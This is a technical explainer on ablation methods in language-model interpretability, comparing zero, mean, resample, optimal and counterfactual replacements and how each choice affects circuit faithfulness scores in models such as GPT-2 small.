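| Replacement | Unit's output | Squared errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −20 | 324 or 484 | 404 |
| Mean (10) | 0 | 4 or 4 | 4 |
| Resample | −2 or 2 | 0 or 16 | 8 |
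| Best constant (10) | 0 | 4 or 4 | 4 |

All four replacements remove the information about whether the component output 9 or 11. Replacing the output with zero does about a hundred times as much damage as replacing it with the mean, because the unit normally receives values near 10. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the mean "slightly more principled" than zero, since an activation of zero has no special meaning.

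The same arithmetic works for any linear unit. If the unit multiplies its input by $c$, and the component's output has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{zero: } c^2(\sigma^2+\mu^2), \qquad \text{mean: } c^2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{resample: } 2c^2\sigma^2.$$

Compared with mean ablation, zero ablation adds the squared mean to the expected squared change in the output, and this term doesn't depend on the current input. Resampling doubles the variance term because the original value and its replacement both vary. This doubling alone can explain a resampling effect twice as large as a mean-ablation effect.

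The mean can also be a poor choice. Suppose instead that the component writes $a = -1$ or $a = +1$ equally often and the next unit computes $a^2$. The unit always outputs 1, so the sign does not affect it, and resampling correctly gives an error of 0. Mean ablation replaces $a$ with 0, a value the component never writes, so the unit outputs 0 and the error is 1. Zero ablation gives the same error here, while a constant of either −1 or +1 would give an error of 0.

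Li and Janson prove that the mean is the best constant replacement for a component's output under squared error when the rest of the model is linear in that output, with coefficients independent of it. Normalisation, MLPs and attention are nonlinear, so this result gives only limited support for mean ablation in transformers. If the component's outputs fall in a narrow range, the later computation may be close to linear over that range, and the mean should then do fairly well.

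### Which mean to use

An average over a task's own prompts preserves what those prompts have in common. In the indirect-object task, the earlier example about Mary, John and the apple, a name always comes next. A head that signals "a name comes next" writes much the same thing on every prompt, so replacing its output with the task average has little effect. Replacing it with an average over general text would remove most of that signal. The task average is therefore better for finding the components that determine which name the model produces, and the general average is better for finding those it needs to produce a name at all.

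The counterfactual mean replaces a removed output with its average over prompts that lack the feature under study. For the indirect-object task, Li and Janson replaced the names in each prompt with random distinct ones, so no name appeared twice and the sentence no longer had a correct answer. Averaging over these prompts instead of the originals made little difference. The average loss gap was 0.0412 with the altered prompts and 0.0405 with the originals.

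Researchers also must decide whether to average each token position separately or pool the positions. Separate averages suit prompts built from a template, because the fifth token plays a similar role in each. In ordinary text the fifth token could be anything, so there is less reason to average positions separately. Li and Janson averaged each position over 20,000 samples, but their prompts varied in length. If only one prompt reaches the last position, the average there is that prompt's own activation, which still contains the information the ablation was meant to remove. They therefore used a single pooled average for all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards.

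One study left the component's output at the beginning-of-sequence token unchanged, even under zero ablation. That token is the same in every prompt and comes before all the others, so the component's output there never varies. Attention heads may attend to it when no other token is relevant. Overwriting the output would disturb those heads without removing any information about the prompt.

### Removing a direction or fixing it at its mean

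The choice between zero and the mean also arises for a single direction $w$ in the residual stream. With $\mu$ now the average stream vector and $w$ of unit length, the two options are

$$h' = h-(w\cdot h)\,w \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h-\big(w\cdot h-w\cdot\mu\big)\,w.$$

Subtracting the whole projection sets the stream's coordinate along $w$ to 0, while subtracting only its deviation from the mean sets the coordinate to its average, $w\cdot\mu$. Both make the coordinate the same for every input, so they remove the same information from the edited stream. But if the coordinate normally ranges from 48 to 52 with a mean of 50, subtracting the whole projection moves the stream by about 50 units, and setting the coordinate to its mean moves it by at most 2. The larger change also affects every other coordinate once the next layer normalises the stream.

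Li and Janson set the coordinate along a direction to its mean when they test methods for reading predictions from a model's intermediate layers. This is usually the safer default, but it can fail in the same way as the mean of −1 and +1. If $w$ separates two classes of input whose coordinates cluster tightly at 48 and 52, the model rarely produces the mean value of 50.

### Deletion, spoofing and total ablation

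Deletion is the loss of the information in the original output, and spoofing is harm from the replacement value itself, for instance when it conflicts with what the remaining components convey about $x$. Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, and depends entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the classifier should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the component's output on $x'$ replaces its output on $x$, the classifier puts all its probability on the wrong label and the loss is infinite, with all but 0.69 of it due to spoofing.

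Spoofing therefore differs from being off-distribution. The classifier in this example never has an unfamiliar activation, but the replacement still gives it the wrong information. Conversely, an unfamiliar value does no harm if later layers respond to it as they would to the original. Li and Janson add that the activations within a layer nearly determine one another, so changing one almost always creates a combination the model has never produced. Distance measures can quantify how unusual the combination is, but even a large distance doesn't prove that later layers compute the wrong result.

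To isolate the effect of deletion, Li and Janson define total ablation, in which the replacement does not depend on the current input. Zero, mean, counterfactual mean, resample, peak and optimal ablation all meet this condition. In a partial ablation, the replacement may still depend on the input. Gaussian noise is partial because the noisy value still contains $A(x)$. Counterfactual ablation is partial because the matched prompt usually shares most of its tokens with the original, so the replacement can contain useful information about the original.

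### Why the best constant gives the smallest loss gap

Li and Janson prove that no other total ablation can have a smaller loss gap than optimal ablation, even if it draws its replacement at random. Let

$$g(a)=\mathbb{E}_X\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(X,a),M(X)\big)$$

be the loss gap for a fixed constant $a$, and let $a^*$ be the constant that minimises it. Now take any total ablation, which draws a random replacement $R$ independently of $X$. Learning that $R=a$ says nothing about the input, so the expected loss given $R=a$ is simply $g(a)$. Averaging over the possible replacements gives

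$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}_R[g(R)]\ \ge\ g(a^*)=\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}.$$

The inequality holds because an average can't be smaller than the minimum. The argument only works if the replacement is independent of the input, because otherwise it could take a favourable value for each prompt. The result therefore doesn't cover counterfactual ablation or added noise, where the replacement depends on the input.

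All total ablations delete the same information, so the excess gap, $\Delta-\Delta_{\mathrm{opt}}$, comes entirely from spoofing. In the example with 9 and 11, spoofing accounts for 400 of the 404 under zero ablation and 4 of the 8 under resampling.

The table shows Li and Janson's fuller results for the 156 attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, including the zero and mean ratios mentioned earlier. The middle row shows the median, across components, of the optimal gap divided by each method's gap.

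| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual mean | Optimal | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0412 | 0.0035 | 0.0296 |
| Median ratio of optimal gap to this gap | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 31.7% | 100% | 88.9% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 0.833 | 0.907 | 1 |

The averages differ even more than the medians. The average optimal gap is about 6% of the average zero gap and 9% of the average mean-ablation gap. Components with large effects contribute most to these averages, so the choice of value seems to matter most for the components that researchers would identify as important.

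The difference between optimal and counterfactual ablation also varies across components. For the median component, the optimal gap was 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the average counterfactual gap was more than eight times the average optimal gap, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference. A plausible explanation is that heads that copy names receive the wrong names from the counterfactual prompt, which harms the model's predictions more than a constant would.

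Li and Janson cite their method's rank correlation of 0.907 with counterfactual ablation as further evidence for it, because counterfactual ablation was previously the best way to limit conflicting information. The correlation shows that the two methods order the components similarly, but it is weaker evidence that either order is correct, because counterfactual ablation can also spoof.

### Limits of the fitted constant

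The optimal constant has no formula, so Li and Janson start from the task mean and improve it by gradient descent. They must repeat the fitting for each component and task. If the descent stops at a poor constant, the measured gap is larger than the true minimum. The constant can also overfit, so it is important to test it on separate data. In an experiment on factual recall, they fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the other 40%.

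For attention heads, they fitted the constant before the head's output projection, because a constant fitted directly in the residual stream could point in directions the head can't write to. This keeps the constant within the head's possible range, but the head may still never produce it. In the example with 9 and 11, the best constant is 10, which the component never writes. A low loss shows that the later layers give nearly the right output with this constant, but they may compute that output in an unusual way.

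Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model didn't previously use for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because keeping unused mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. That argument is not very convincing for the indirect-object task. Heimersheim and Nanda describe it as a standard example of a task with backup heads, which take over when an experimenter ablates a head that normally copies the name.

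A constant can contain information about the dataset even though it contains none about the current input. If the answer to every prompt is "Paris", a constant that raises the score of "Paris" could replace the component that looks up the answer, and the loss gap would be close to zero. The mean has the same weakness. Varying the answers across prompts greatly reduces this problem.

The optimal gap can underestimate the information lost by removing a component, but it can also overestimate it. If the component's output always conveys something definite, there may be no value that means "unknown", and even the best constant will give the later layers false information.

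Li and Janson also suggest fitting several constants and using whichever works best for each input. If a handful of constants reproduce the model's behaviour, the component may be sorting inputs into a few classes. In the first example, two constants, 9 and 11, remove all the error. Because the choice of constant depends on the input, this method is no longer a total ablation, but it tests a more specific claim about what the component does.

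### Where zero or the most common value works better

Zero ablation did significantly less damage than mean ablation in an early test on image networks. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed growing numbers of feature maps from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. A feature map is one filter's output at every location in the image. They replaced each map either with zeros or with its average at each location. Because zeros did less damage, they used them in the rest of their experiments.

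The hidden layers of these networks apply a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Zero is therefore probably a common value that indicates a feature is absent, while the average may be a weak positive value everywhere, a pattern that fits few real images. Morcos and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they warned that fixing a unit at a value it rarely takes would probably damage performance drastically. An attention head or MLP in a transformer writes to the residual stream without a final ReLU, so there is less reason to expect zero to be a natural value for its whole output.

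Another way to make zero a neutral value is to train with dropout, which sets random activations to zero. Li and Janson point out that this changes the model under study. Dropout also encourages redundancy, which makes functions harder to locate.

Peak ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value, estimated from a histogram. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, used the midpoint of the fullest bin. Their neurons were the individual channels of attention heads before the output projection. Most had activations distributed roughly symmetrically around zero, so their mean and peak were both close to zero. A minority did not, including a neuron in the language model RoBERTa whose distribution had two peaks, neither at zero.

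One study removed random sets of neurons from two text generators, OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, and from RoBERTa and an image transformer. Each test was repeated with three random selections of neurons. The table gives the percentage of top predictions that were correct.

| Model and share of neurons removed | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 50% | 60.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 48.0 |
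| RoBERTa, 50% | 73.0 | 52.6 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| RoBERTa, 90% | 73.0 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| Image transformer, 50% | 80.3 | 47.7 | 48.7 | 48.7 |

Peak ablation had a small advantage in the text models when half the neurons were removed, but not in the image transformer. In RoBERTa, it did worst of the three methods when 90% were removed. Peak ablation sets each removed neuron to its most common value, but these values may not occur together. When many neurons are removed at once, as in these experiments, the result can be an unusual vector even though each entry is common on its own.

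Resampling was much worse, at 18–27% accuracy for Mistral with half its neurons replaced. However, the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or text generated by OPT, whereas the test text came from the Pile. The result shows that activations from such inputs can be very disruptive, but it does not fairly test resampling from the reference distribution.

### Adding noise to the prompt

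Adding noise is a common way to remove information about a fact. Experimenters usually add it to the embeddings of the tokens that name the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", with a standard deviation three times that of normal embeddings. They then restore one component's output from a run without noise and check whether the correct answer returns. Copying activations from one run into another is called activation patching.

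Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with token replacement, which swaps the subject for a similar one, such as "Colosseum" for "Eiffel Tower". They tested GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of factual prompts and restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time. Recovery peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely visible with token replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

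The two methods also found different heads on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. When Zhang and Nanda scored heads by the probability of the correct answer, noise found one of the two known heads that detect repeated names, and none of the three main heads that copy the answer. Token replacement found none of the heads that detect repeated names and one of the heads that copy the answer. Both methods missed much of the known mechanism, so neither is enough on its own to find it.

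Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model by giving it off-distribution input. One head in the first layer normally attends from the repeated name to its earlier occurrence, which helps the model answer. Noise largely removed this attention pattern, and the test then scored the head as harmful. Token replacement produced no such result. Zhang and Nanda say this evidence is only tentative. Noise also didn't always give sharper peaks, since token replacement concentrated the effect more on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

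Noise can also remove too little information. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noise slightly weaker than usual can let the model recover the correct answer. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL with a fitted constant instead of adding noise to them. The average probability of the correct answer was 30.6% with clean prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant, which suggests that the noisy embeddings still contained some information about the subject.

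The constant also changed which layers appeared to matter. Restoring a window of five attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant and up to 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The higher peak is partly a result of the method, because Li and Janson fitted the constant to make the restored component perform as well as possible. The low average with the constant is more persuasive, because the same fitting could have raised it too.

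### Taking the value from a matched prompt

Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens in the prompt rather than adding noise, because the altered prompt is still an ordinary input. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer matched prompts to zero, mean or noise ablation. Matched prompts let a researcher change one feature while keeping others fixed, and they tend to move the model less far off-distribution. To measure the effect, Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, because probability can miss components that lower the score of the correct answer.

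The choice of matched prompt determines what the experiment can find. If a researcher inserts activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in", changes in the answer point to components that handle the landmark. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt instead tests where the model represents the language. A component that only signals "the answer is a place" produces much the same output for both landmarks, so the Louvre prompt won't reveal it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts when exploring, and a wide range of differences when checking a complete explanation.

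Patching can run in two directions. Noising, which doesn't require random noise, inserts activations from the altered prompt into the clean run to test whether the original activations were necessary. Denoising inserts clean activations into the altered run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. If the model needs both components $A$ and $B$, noising either one breaks the answer, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough, noising one has no effect, but denoising one restores the answer. Ablation resembles noising, so it can miss components that have a substitute.

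Matched prompts aren't always available. Li and Janson note that someone has to design them for each task, usually with the same tokens in all but a few positions. This is easy for sentences with interchangeable names, but much harder for general text prediction.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, argue that replacing a component's output tests something different from deleting it. They studied factual recall in GPT-2 small, using 500 pairs of prompts matched by the model's confidence and each layer's contribution to the answer. They either zeroed a component's write at the last token or replaced it with the write from the matched prompt. For the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by", replacing the first layer's MLP write with the one from "Cologne Carnival can be found in" moved "Yahoo" from first to 95th place among the predictions.

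Guo and colleagues scored each intervention by the average squared change in logit difference, divided by twice the variance of the logit difference across prompts. For the first MLP, swapping scored 0.181 and zeroing about 0.078. This MLP ranked first among the model's 24 attention and MLP sublayers under swapping, but ninth under zeroing. They conclude that the MLP carries content for which a wrong value is worse than none. Matching the donor precisely made little difference, since random donors from the same task scored 0.202 and donors from the indirect-object task scored 0.196.

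Under the linear formulas, if a component's average write doesn't affect the answer, swapping scores twice as high as zeroing because two varying values differ more from each other than one differs from its mean. The measured ratio was 2.3, so most of the difference could come from this doubling. Mean ablation scored 0.103, a little over half the score for swapping. That is higher than the score for zeroing, which can't happen in the linear case, although its 95% interval extends down to 0.078.

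The doubling applies to every component, so it can't by itself explain why the first MLP rises from ninth place to first. Zeroing also adds the square of each component's average contribution, which could move components with large averages up the ranking. Mean ablation removes that term and ranks the MLP first, which fits this explanation. However, Guo and colleagues report in their appendix that zeroing also ranks the MLP first. This contradicts the ninth place in the main text, so it's unclear how much the two rankings differ.

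## Ablating many components at once to test a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, often with the connections between them, that researchers claim is enough to produce a behaviour. They test this claim by ablating many components at once, so distortions from the replacement values can add up.

There are two main tests. A removal test ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. If the behaviour breaks, the circuit is necessary for it. A keep-only test ablates everything except the circuit, which is sufficient if the behaviour survives. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit's behaviour matches the intact model's.

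A circuit may pass a test of sufficiency but fail a test of necessity if a backup component can take over when the circuit is ablated. The reverse can also happen, since a layer that every task depends on is necessary for all of them but can't perform any of them alone.

### Why keep-only tests disturb the model more

Gemma 2 2B has 234 attention heads and MLPs. If a circuit contains 24 of them, a removal test replaces those 24 outputs and a keep-only test replaces the other 210. In the keep-only test, the remaining components read a stream that consists mostly of replacement values, which changes their outputs.

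A simple calculation shows how the shift grows. Suppose $m$ replaced components each write a number, independently, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared change in their sum is

$$\text{zero: } m^2\mu^2 + m\sigma^2, \qquad \text{mean: } m\sigma^2, \qquad \text{resample: } 2m\sigma^2.$$

With $\mu=\sigma=1$, increasing the number of replacements from 24 to 210 multiplies the change by about 74 for zero ablation and by about 9 for the other two methods. Real writes are vectors whose averages can partly cancel, so the growth under zero ablation may be much slower. The formula also leaves out changes in the surviving components.

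### Choices that change the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. They then retested several published circuits, including the best-known one, which performs the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The researchers who found that circuit had reported that it recovered 87% of the intact model's logit difference between the two names. If $D_M(x)$ is the intact model's logit difference on prompt $x$ and $D_C(x)$ is the difference when only the circuit is kept, their score was

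$$100 \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[D_C(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[D_M(x)]}.$$

A score of 100% means that, on average, the circuit favours the right name as strongly as the whole model does. A score above 100% is also a mismatch, because the circuit then favours the right name more strongly.

**Nodes or edges.** A node is a component, and an edge is the connection by which one component reads another's output. Counting the embedding as a component, component $i$ in a keep-only test reads

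$$\sum_{j\in K_i} A_j + \sum_{j\notin K_i} \tilde a_j,$$

where $K_i$ is the set of earlier components whose outputs still reach $i$, $A_j$ is a component's output in the ablated run, and $\tilde a_j$ is its replacement. Node ablation uses the same kept components for every $i$, whereas edge ablation can use a different set for each. Node ablation therefore keeps every connection between two kept heads, including connections that the circuit leaves out.

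The original researchers defined the indirect-object circuit by its edges but tested it by ablating nodes. Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead and got substantially higher scores. With edge ablation at the circuit's own token positions, the median score was well over 100%. They found this concerning because that version of the test best represents the original hypothesis.

The indirect-object circuit specifies the token positions at which each component matters. Ablating at every position, instead of only those the circuit specifies, consistently lowered the score.

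**Replacement value and reference dataset.** The original test used mean ablation, averaging over prompts with three unrelated names. Resampling from the same kind of prompt gave lower scores, although the difference was statistically clear only for node ablation. The score also rose steadily as more prompts were averaged. The original average used only about seven prompts per sentence template, so it still contains traces of particular names and may behave partly like a resampled value.

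Denoising runs the model on an altered prompt and restores the circuit's activations from the original prompt. It resembles a keep-only test but is less strict, because information from the original prompt can pass through edges outside the circuit.

When a circuit's logit difference is scored as a percentage of the intact model's, the score depends on whether the averaging over prompts comes before or after the division. Suppose the intact model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit gives 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the indirect-object circuit.

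The percentages for individual prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the intact model's logit difference is close to zero. The circuit also scored higher on prompts that introduce the repeated name first than on those that introduce it second. The average can therefore be good even when the circuit doesn't behave like the model on many prompts, so Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases too.

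### How the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues argue that the best circuit depends on the ablation as well as the set of prompts, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. They demonstrate this with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of their programs computes the proportion of characters up to each position that are the letter x.

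In this model, one edge runs from the embedding to an attention head, which uses only the position information the edge carries. That information is the same for every prompt, so resampling the edge preserves it, and the circuit can leave the edge out. Zeroing the edge destroys the information, so a circuit tested that way must include the edge.

An earlier benchmark defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but used resampling to search for it, and none of the three search algorithms fully recovered it. After Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using resampling and adapted the algorithms to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

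The same issue arises in the indirect-object task. With zero ablation, the circuit has to include the components that carry the information that a name comes next. Mean ablation supplies this information if the mean is taken over the task dataset, but mostly doesn't if it is taken over a general dataset. The researcher therefore has to specify the reference dataset to define the task.

A precise question often determines which ablation to use, but choosing between mean and resample ablation is harder. Let $f(x,Y)$ be the output when the circuit processes prompt $x$ and the rest of the model has activations $Y$ from a random reference prompt. A natural target is the average output, $\mathbb{E}_Y f(x,Y)$. Averaging over many resamples estimates this directly, while mean ablation computes $f(x,\mathbb{E}[Y])$. The two are equal if $f$ is linear in $Y$, so the lower resampling scores on the indirect-object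 circuit probably reflect nonlinear effects.

Mean ablation and resampling can give very different results. Researchers had used mean ablation to test a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, but the circuit's score fell to zero under resampling. If the information about the athlete is missing, mean ablation still leaves the model a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. Resampling supplies information about an athlete from another sport, which pushes the model towards a specific wrong answer.

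### Causal scrubbing

A keep-only test checks which components matter, but not what they do. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests both. It starts from a hypothesis that says which components matter and which feature of the prompt each one carries. The test then resamples as much as the hypothesis allows:

1. If the hypothesis says that a component carries a feature, replace its output with its output on a random prompt that has the same value of that feature.
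2. If the hypothesis says that a component is irrelevant, replace its output with its output on any random prompt.
3. Apply the same rules to the inputs of each component that matters, working back from the output to the embedding.
4. Compare the model's performance before and after the replacements.

Suppose the hypothesis is that a head carries only the identity of the repeated name. The test can then replace the head's output on a prompt that repeats "Mary" with its output on any other prompt that repeats "Mary". If later layers also use other information in that output, such as the order of the names, resampling scrambles that information and performance may fall. An ordinary keep-only test would miss this because it leaves the head's whole output in place.

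The full method treats each path from input to output separately, so one component can receive different replacements on different paths. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP sublayers, which give $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, paths even before attention is split into heads. Miller and colleagues call the approach rigorous but often intractable, and left it out of their experiments. Causal scrubbing can also create off-distribution combinations of activations, so performance can fall even when the hypothesis is right.

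### Finding circuits with optimal ablation

Replacing a single component's output with the best constant usually does much less damage than replacing it with zero, its mean or a resampled value. Li and Janson extended this comparison to whole circuits. They searched for small sets of edges with a small loss gap, and fitted one constant per component for all its ablated outgoing edges.

The best constants depend on which edges the circuit keeps. This rules out ACDC, a standard search algorithm that ablates one edge at a time, because it would need to refit the constants at every step. Li and Janson instead gave each edge a probability of belonging to the circuit. They repeatedly sampled edges to keep, ablate or partly ablate, and used gradient descent to improve the probabilities and the constants together. Their search also worked better than ACDC with ordinary counterfactual ablation. On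 the indirect-object task, it found a circuit with 385 edges, 52% fewer than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable loss gap.

For circuits of 1,000 edges on the same task, optimal ablation gave a loss gap 32% lower than counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than mean ablation and 88% lower than resampling. Optimal ablation can't do worse than the mean or resampling if the search works well, so the size of the improvement matters most. It suggests that much of the apparent failure of small circuits comes from the values that replace the other components.

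Li and Janson also tested manually found circuits for the indirect-object task and for a task in which the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. The table shows how much lower the loss gap was for the circuits found by their search than for the manual ones. The circuits from the search were the same size as the manual ones with optimal ablation and smaller with the other methods.

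| Evaluation method | Indirect-object task | Later-year task |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal ablation | 29% lower | 42% lower |
| Mean, resample and counterfactual ablation | 84–85% lower | 70–84% lower |

Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits probably capture the important components, since they are based on a detailed understanding of the model. They therefore attribute these circuits' poor scores under the other methods to spoofing, and argue that optimal ablation evaluates circuits better.

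The argument is plausible but inconclusive, because it assumes the manual circuits are right. Fitted constants might also compensate for missing components in any circuit, which would narrow the gap between good circuits and bad ones. Comparing the manual circuits with random edge sets of the same size, with constants fitted for each, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Removal and keep-only scores under three replacements

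*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) compared the two tests in a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Oskin treated each MLP neuron and each channel of each attention head as a separate component, 46,080 in total. Oskin scored each component by how much its write directly raised or lowered the logit of the predicted token, and chose those with the largest positive contributions.

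| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the circuit: prediction changed | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the circuit: prediction preserved | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The removal scores differ by at most seven points, but the keep-only score is eleven times as high under zero ablation as under resampling. Oskin argues that the removal scores are stable because the contributions are large, so removing them matters whatever value takes their place. The keep-only scores differ because most of what the model writes to the residual stream lowers the predicted token's logit. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes this effect, which can make the logit higher than in the intact model. Oskin therefore considers zero the least informative replacement and the one that most inflates the circuit's score.

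That explanation seems incomplete. In this model, the contributions that oppose the predicted token typically total about 20 times the net contribution, so the supporting contributions must total about 21 times the net. If a circuit accounts for 90% of the net, the support and opposition outside it are almost equal. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes both, so the direct effects should nearly cancel.

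Support for rival tokens may matter more. Zeroing the rest of the model removes that support, while resampling can add support for another prompt's answer. In a related test, Oskin zeroed every component at the position being predicted, leaving only the token's embedding there, and the model still made its original prediction in 12% of cases. Some of the 33% may therefore not need a circuit.

Oskin also searched for small sufficient sets, using zero ablation and excluding predictions that the embedding alone could make. The search started from a set whose removal changed the prediction, added components that supplied missing input, and then cut every component it could. It found sufficient sets for 115 predictions, with a median size of eight components. Eight random components never reproduced the prediction, and the eight with the largest contributions did so 7% of the time.

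These sets aren't unique. Starting the search from random components often led to a different set, and about a fifth of these pairs of sets shared no components. The search also uses the known answer at every step, so it shows that a small sufficient set exists but doesn't provide a way to predict which components it contains.

To test whether the result depended on using zeros, Oskin ran a different search with two kinds of replacement. The search needed a median of 16 components with zeros in place of the rest, and 18 with a fitted linear map of each layer's input instead. The similar sizes are some evidence that the result doesn't depend on zeros. But the map's output depends on the current prompt, so it can pass on information about the answer, and the comparison doesn't show that equally small sets would work under mean or resample ablation.

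### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and science questions. They used two gradient-based methods to estimate each component's importance and selected the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts per task. They defined the task's circuit as the components selected for at least half the prompts. They did this once with whole heads and MLPs, and again with individual MLP neurons.

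With EAP-IG, the first gradient method, whole-component circuits were highly consistent. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of the components selected for a single prompt, compared with only 3.9% for neurons.

Li and Subramani then removed the circuits. Their necessity score is the accuracy lost when they remove a circuit, minus the loss when they remove a random set of the same size and mix of component types, divided by the intact model's accuracy. Their specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit, minus the average loss when they remove another task's circuit. They ran both tests with zero ablation and again with mean ablation. The table gives the EAP-IG averages.

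| | Whole components: zero | Whole components: mean | Neurons: zero | Neurons: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 1.6 | 29.4 | 36.1 |

Removing another task's whole-component circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own, which makes sense because the circuits overlapped heavily. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but they left out most of the neurons that mattered for any one prompt.

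These conclusions barely changed under mean ablation, which agrees with Oskin's stable removal scores. Li and Subramani ran only removal tests, so their results don't show whether keep-only scores are equally stable. The choice of gradient method mattered more than the type of ablation. For the same task, the two methods' whole-component circuits overlapped by an average of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

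### A head whose effect disappeared under mean ablation

Different ways of removing a component can also give sharply different results in individual cases. An informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents the residual stream as a combination of learned features. One feature in layer 12 responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing one attention head in that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, suggesting a simple circuit in which the head drives the feature. But replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%.

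The experimenter attributed the difference to zero being off-distribution and concluded that the simple circuit didn't hold up. But the mean came from the same test prompts, which all contained a repeated token, so it would preserve any signal from the head that a token was repeated. Using the mean over matched prompts without repetition would be a better test. The experiment covered one feature in one layer, with no resampling, so it illustrates the problem but provides little evidence of how common it is.

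### What a circuit claim must state

Another researcher can reproduce a circuit result only if the report specifies:

- the units of the circuit, such as heads, neurons or edges, and the method that selected them;
- whether the test removes the circuit or keeps only the circuit, and whether it starts from the original or the altered prompt;
- the token positions of the ablation;
- the replacement value, the reference dataset, the number of prompts in any average, and whether the average is separate for each position;
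- the metric, the order of averaging, and the spread across individual prompts;
- the scores of suitable controls, such as random sets of the same size and type, circuits for other tasks, and an empty circuit.

Some of these choices follow from the claim being tested. Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for a circuit that consists of edges, and position-specific ablation for one defined at particular positions. If the claim doesn't determine the replacement value, it helps to report results for several values.

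The number of test prompts can also affect the result. Oskin compared a circuit that included its components' upstream sources with an equally large set of the components that contributed most directly. On 28 predictions, keeping only the circuit preserved 54% of them, while keeping only the other set preserved 32%. On 150 predictions, the other set did better, preserving 65% compared with the circuit's 60%.

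## How later layers respond to an ablation

After an ablation, later components can change what they write to the residual stream and offset most of the damage. A component that contributes a lot to the output can therefore appear unimportant in an ablation test.

### Direct and total effects

The direct effect of a component is what its write adds to a token's logit, with every other write held at its value in the intact run. If $w_c$ is the write and $u_t$ is the output vector for token $t$, with the learned gains of the final normalisation folded in, then in a model with RMSNorm

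$$\mathrm{DE}_c(t)=\frac{w_c\cdot u_t}{\mathrm{RMS}(h_L)}.$$

The denominator comes from the intact run, so the direct effects of all components and the embedding sum to the logit. Only a write at the position where the model makes its prediction has a direct effect. Writes at other positions can influence the prediction only if an attention head carries them there.

The total effect is the change in the logit when the experimenter replaces the write and lets every later component recompute. The table shows an invented example that sets head A's write to zero and keeps the final normalisation fixed.

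| Source | Contribution in the intact run | Contribution without head A |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Later head B | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Later MLP | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| Everything else | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Logit of the correct token | 5.0 | 4.4 |

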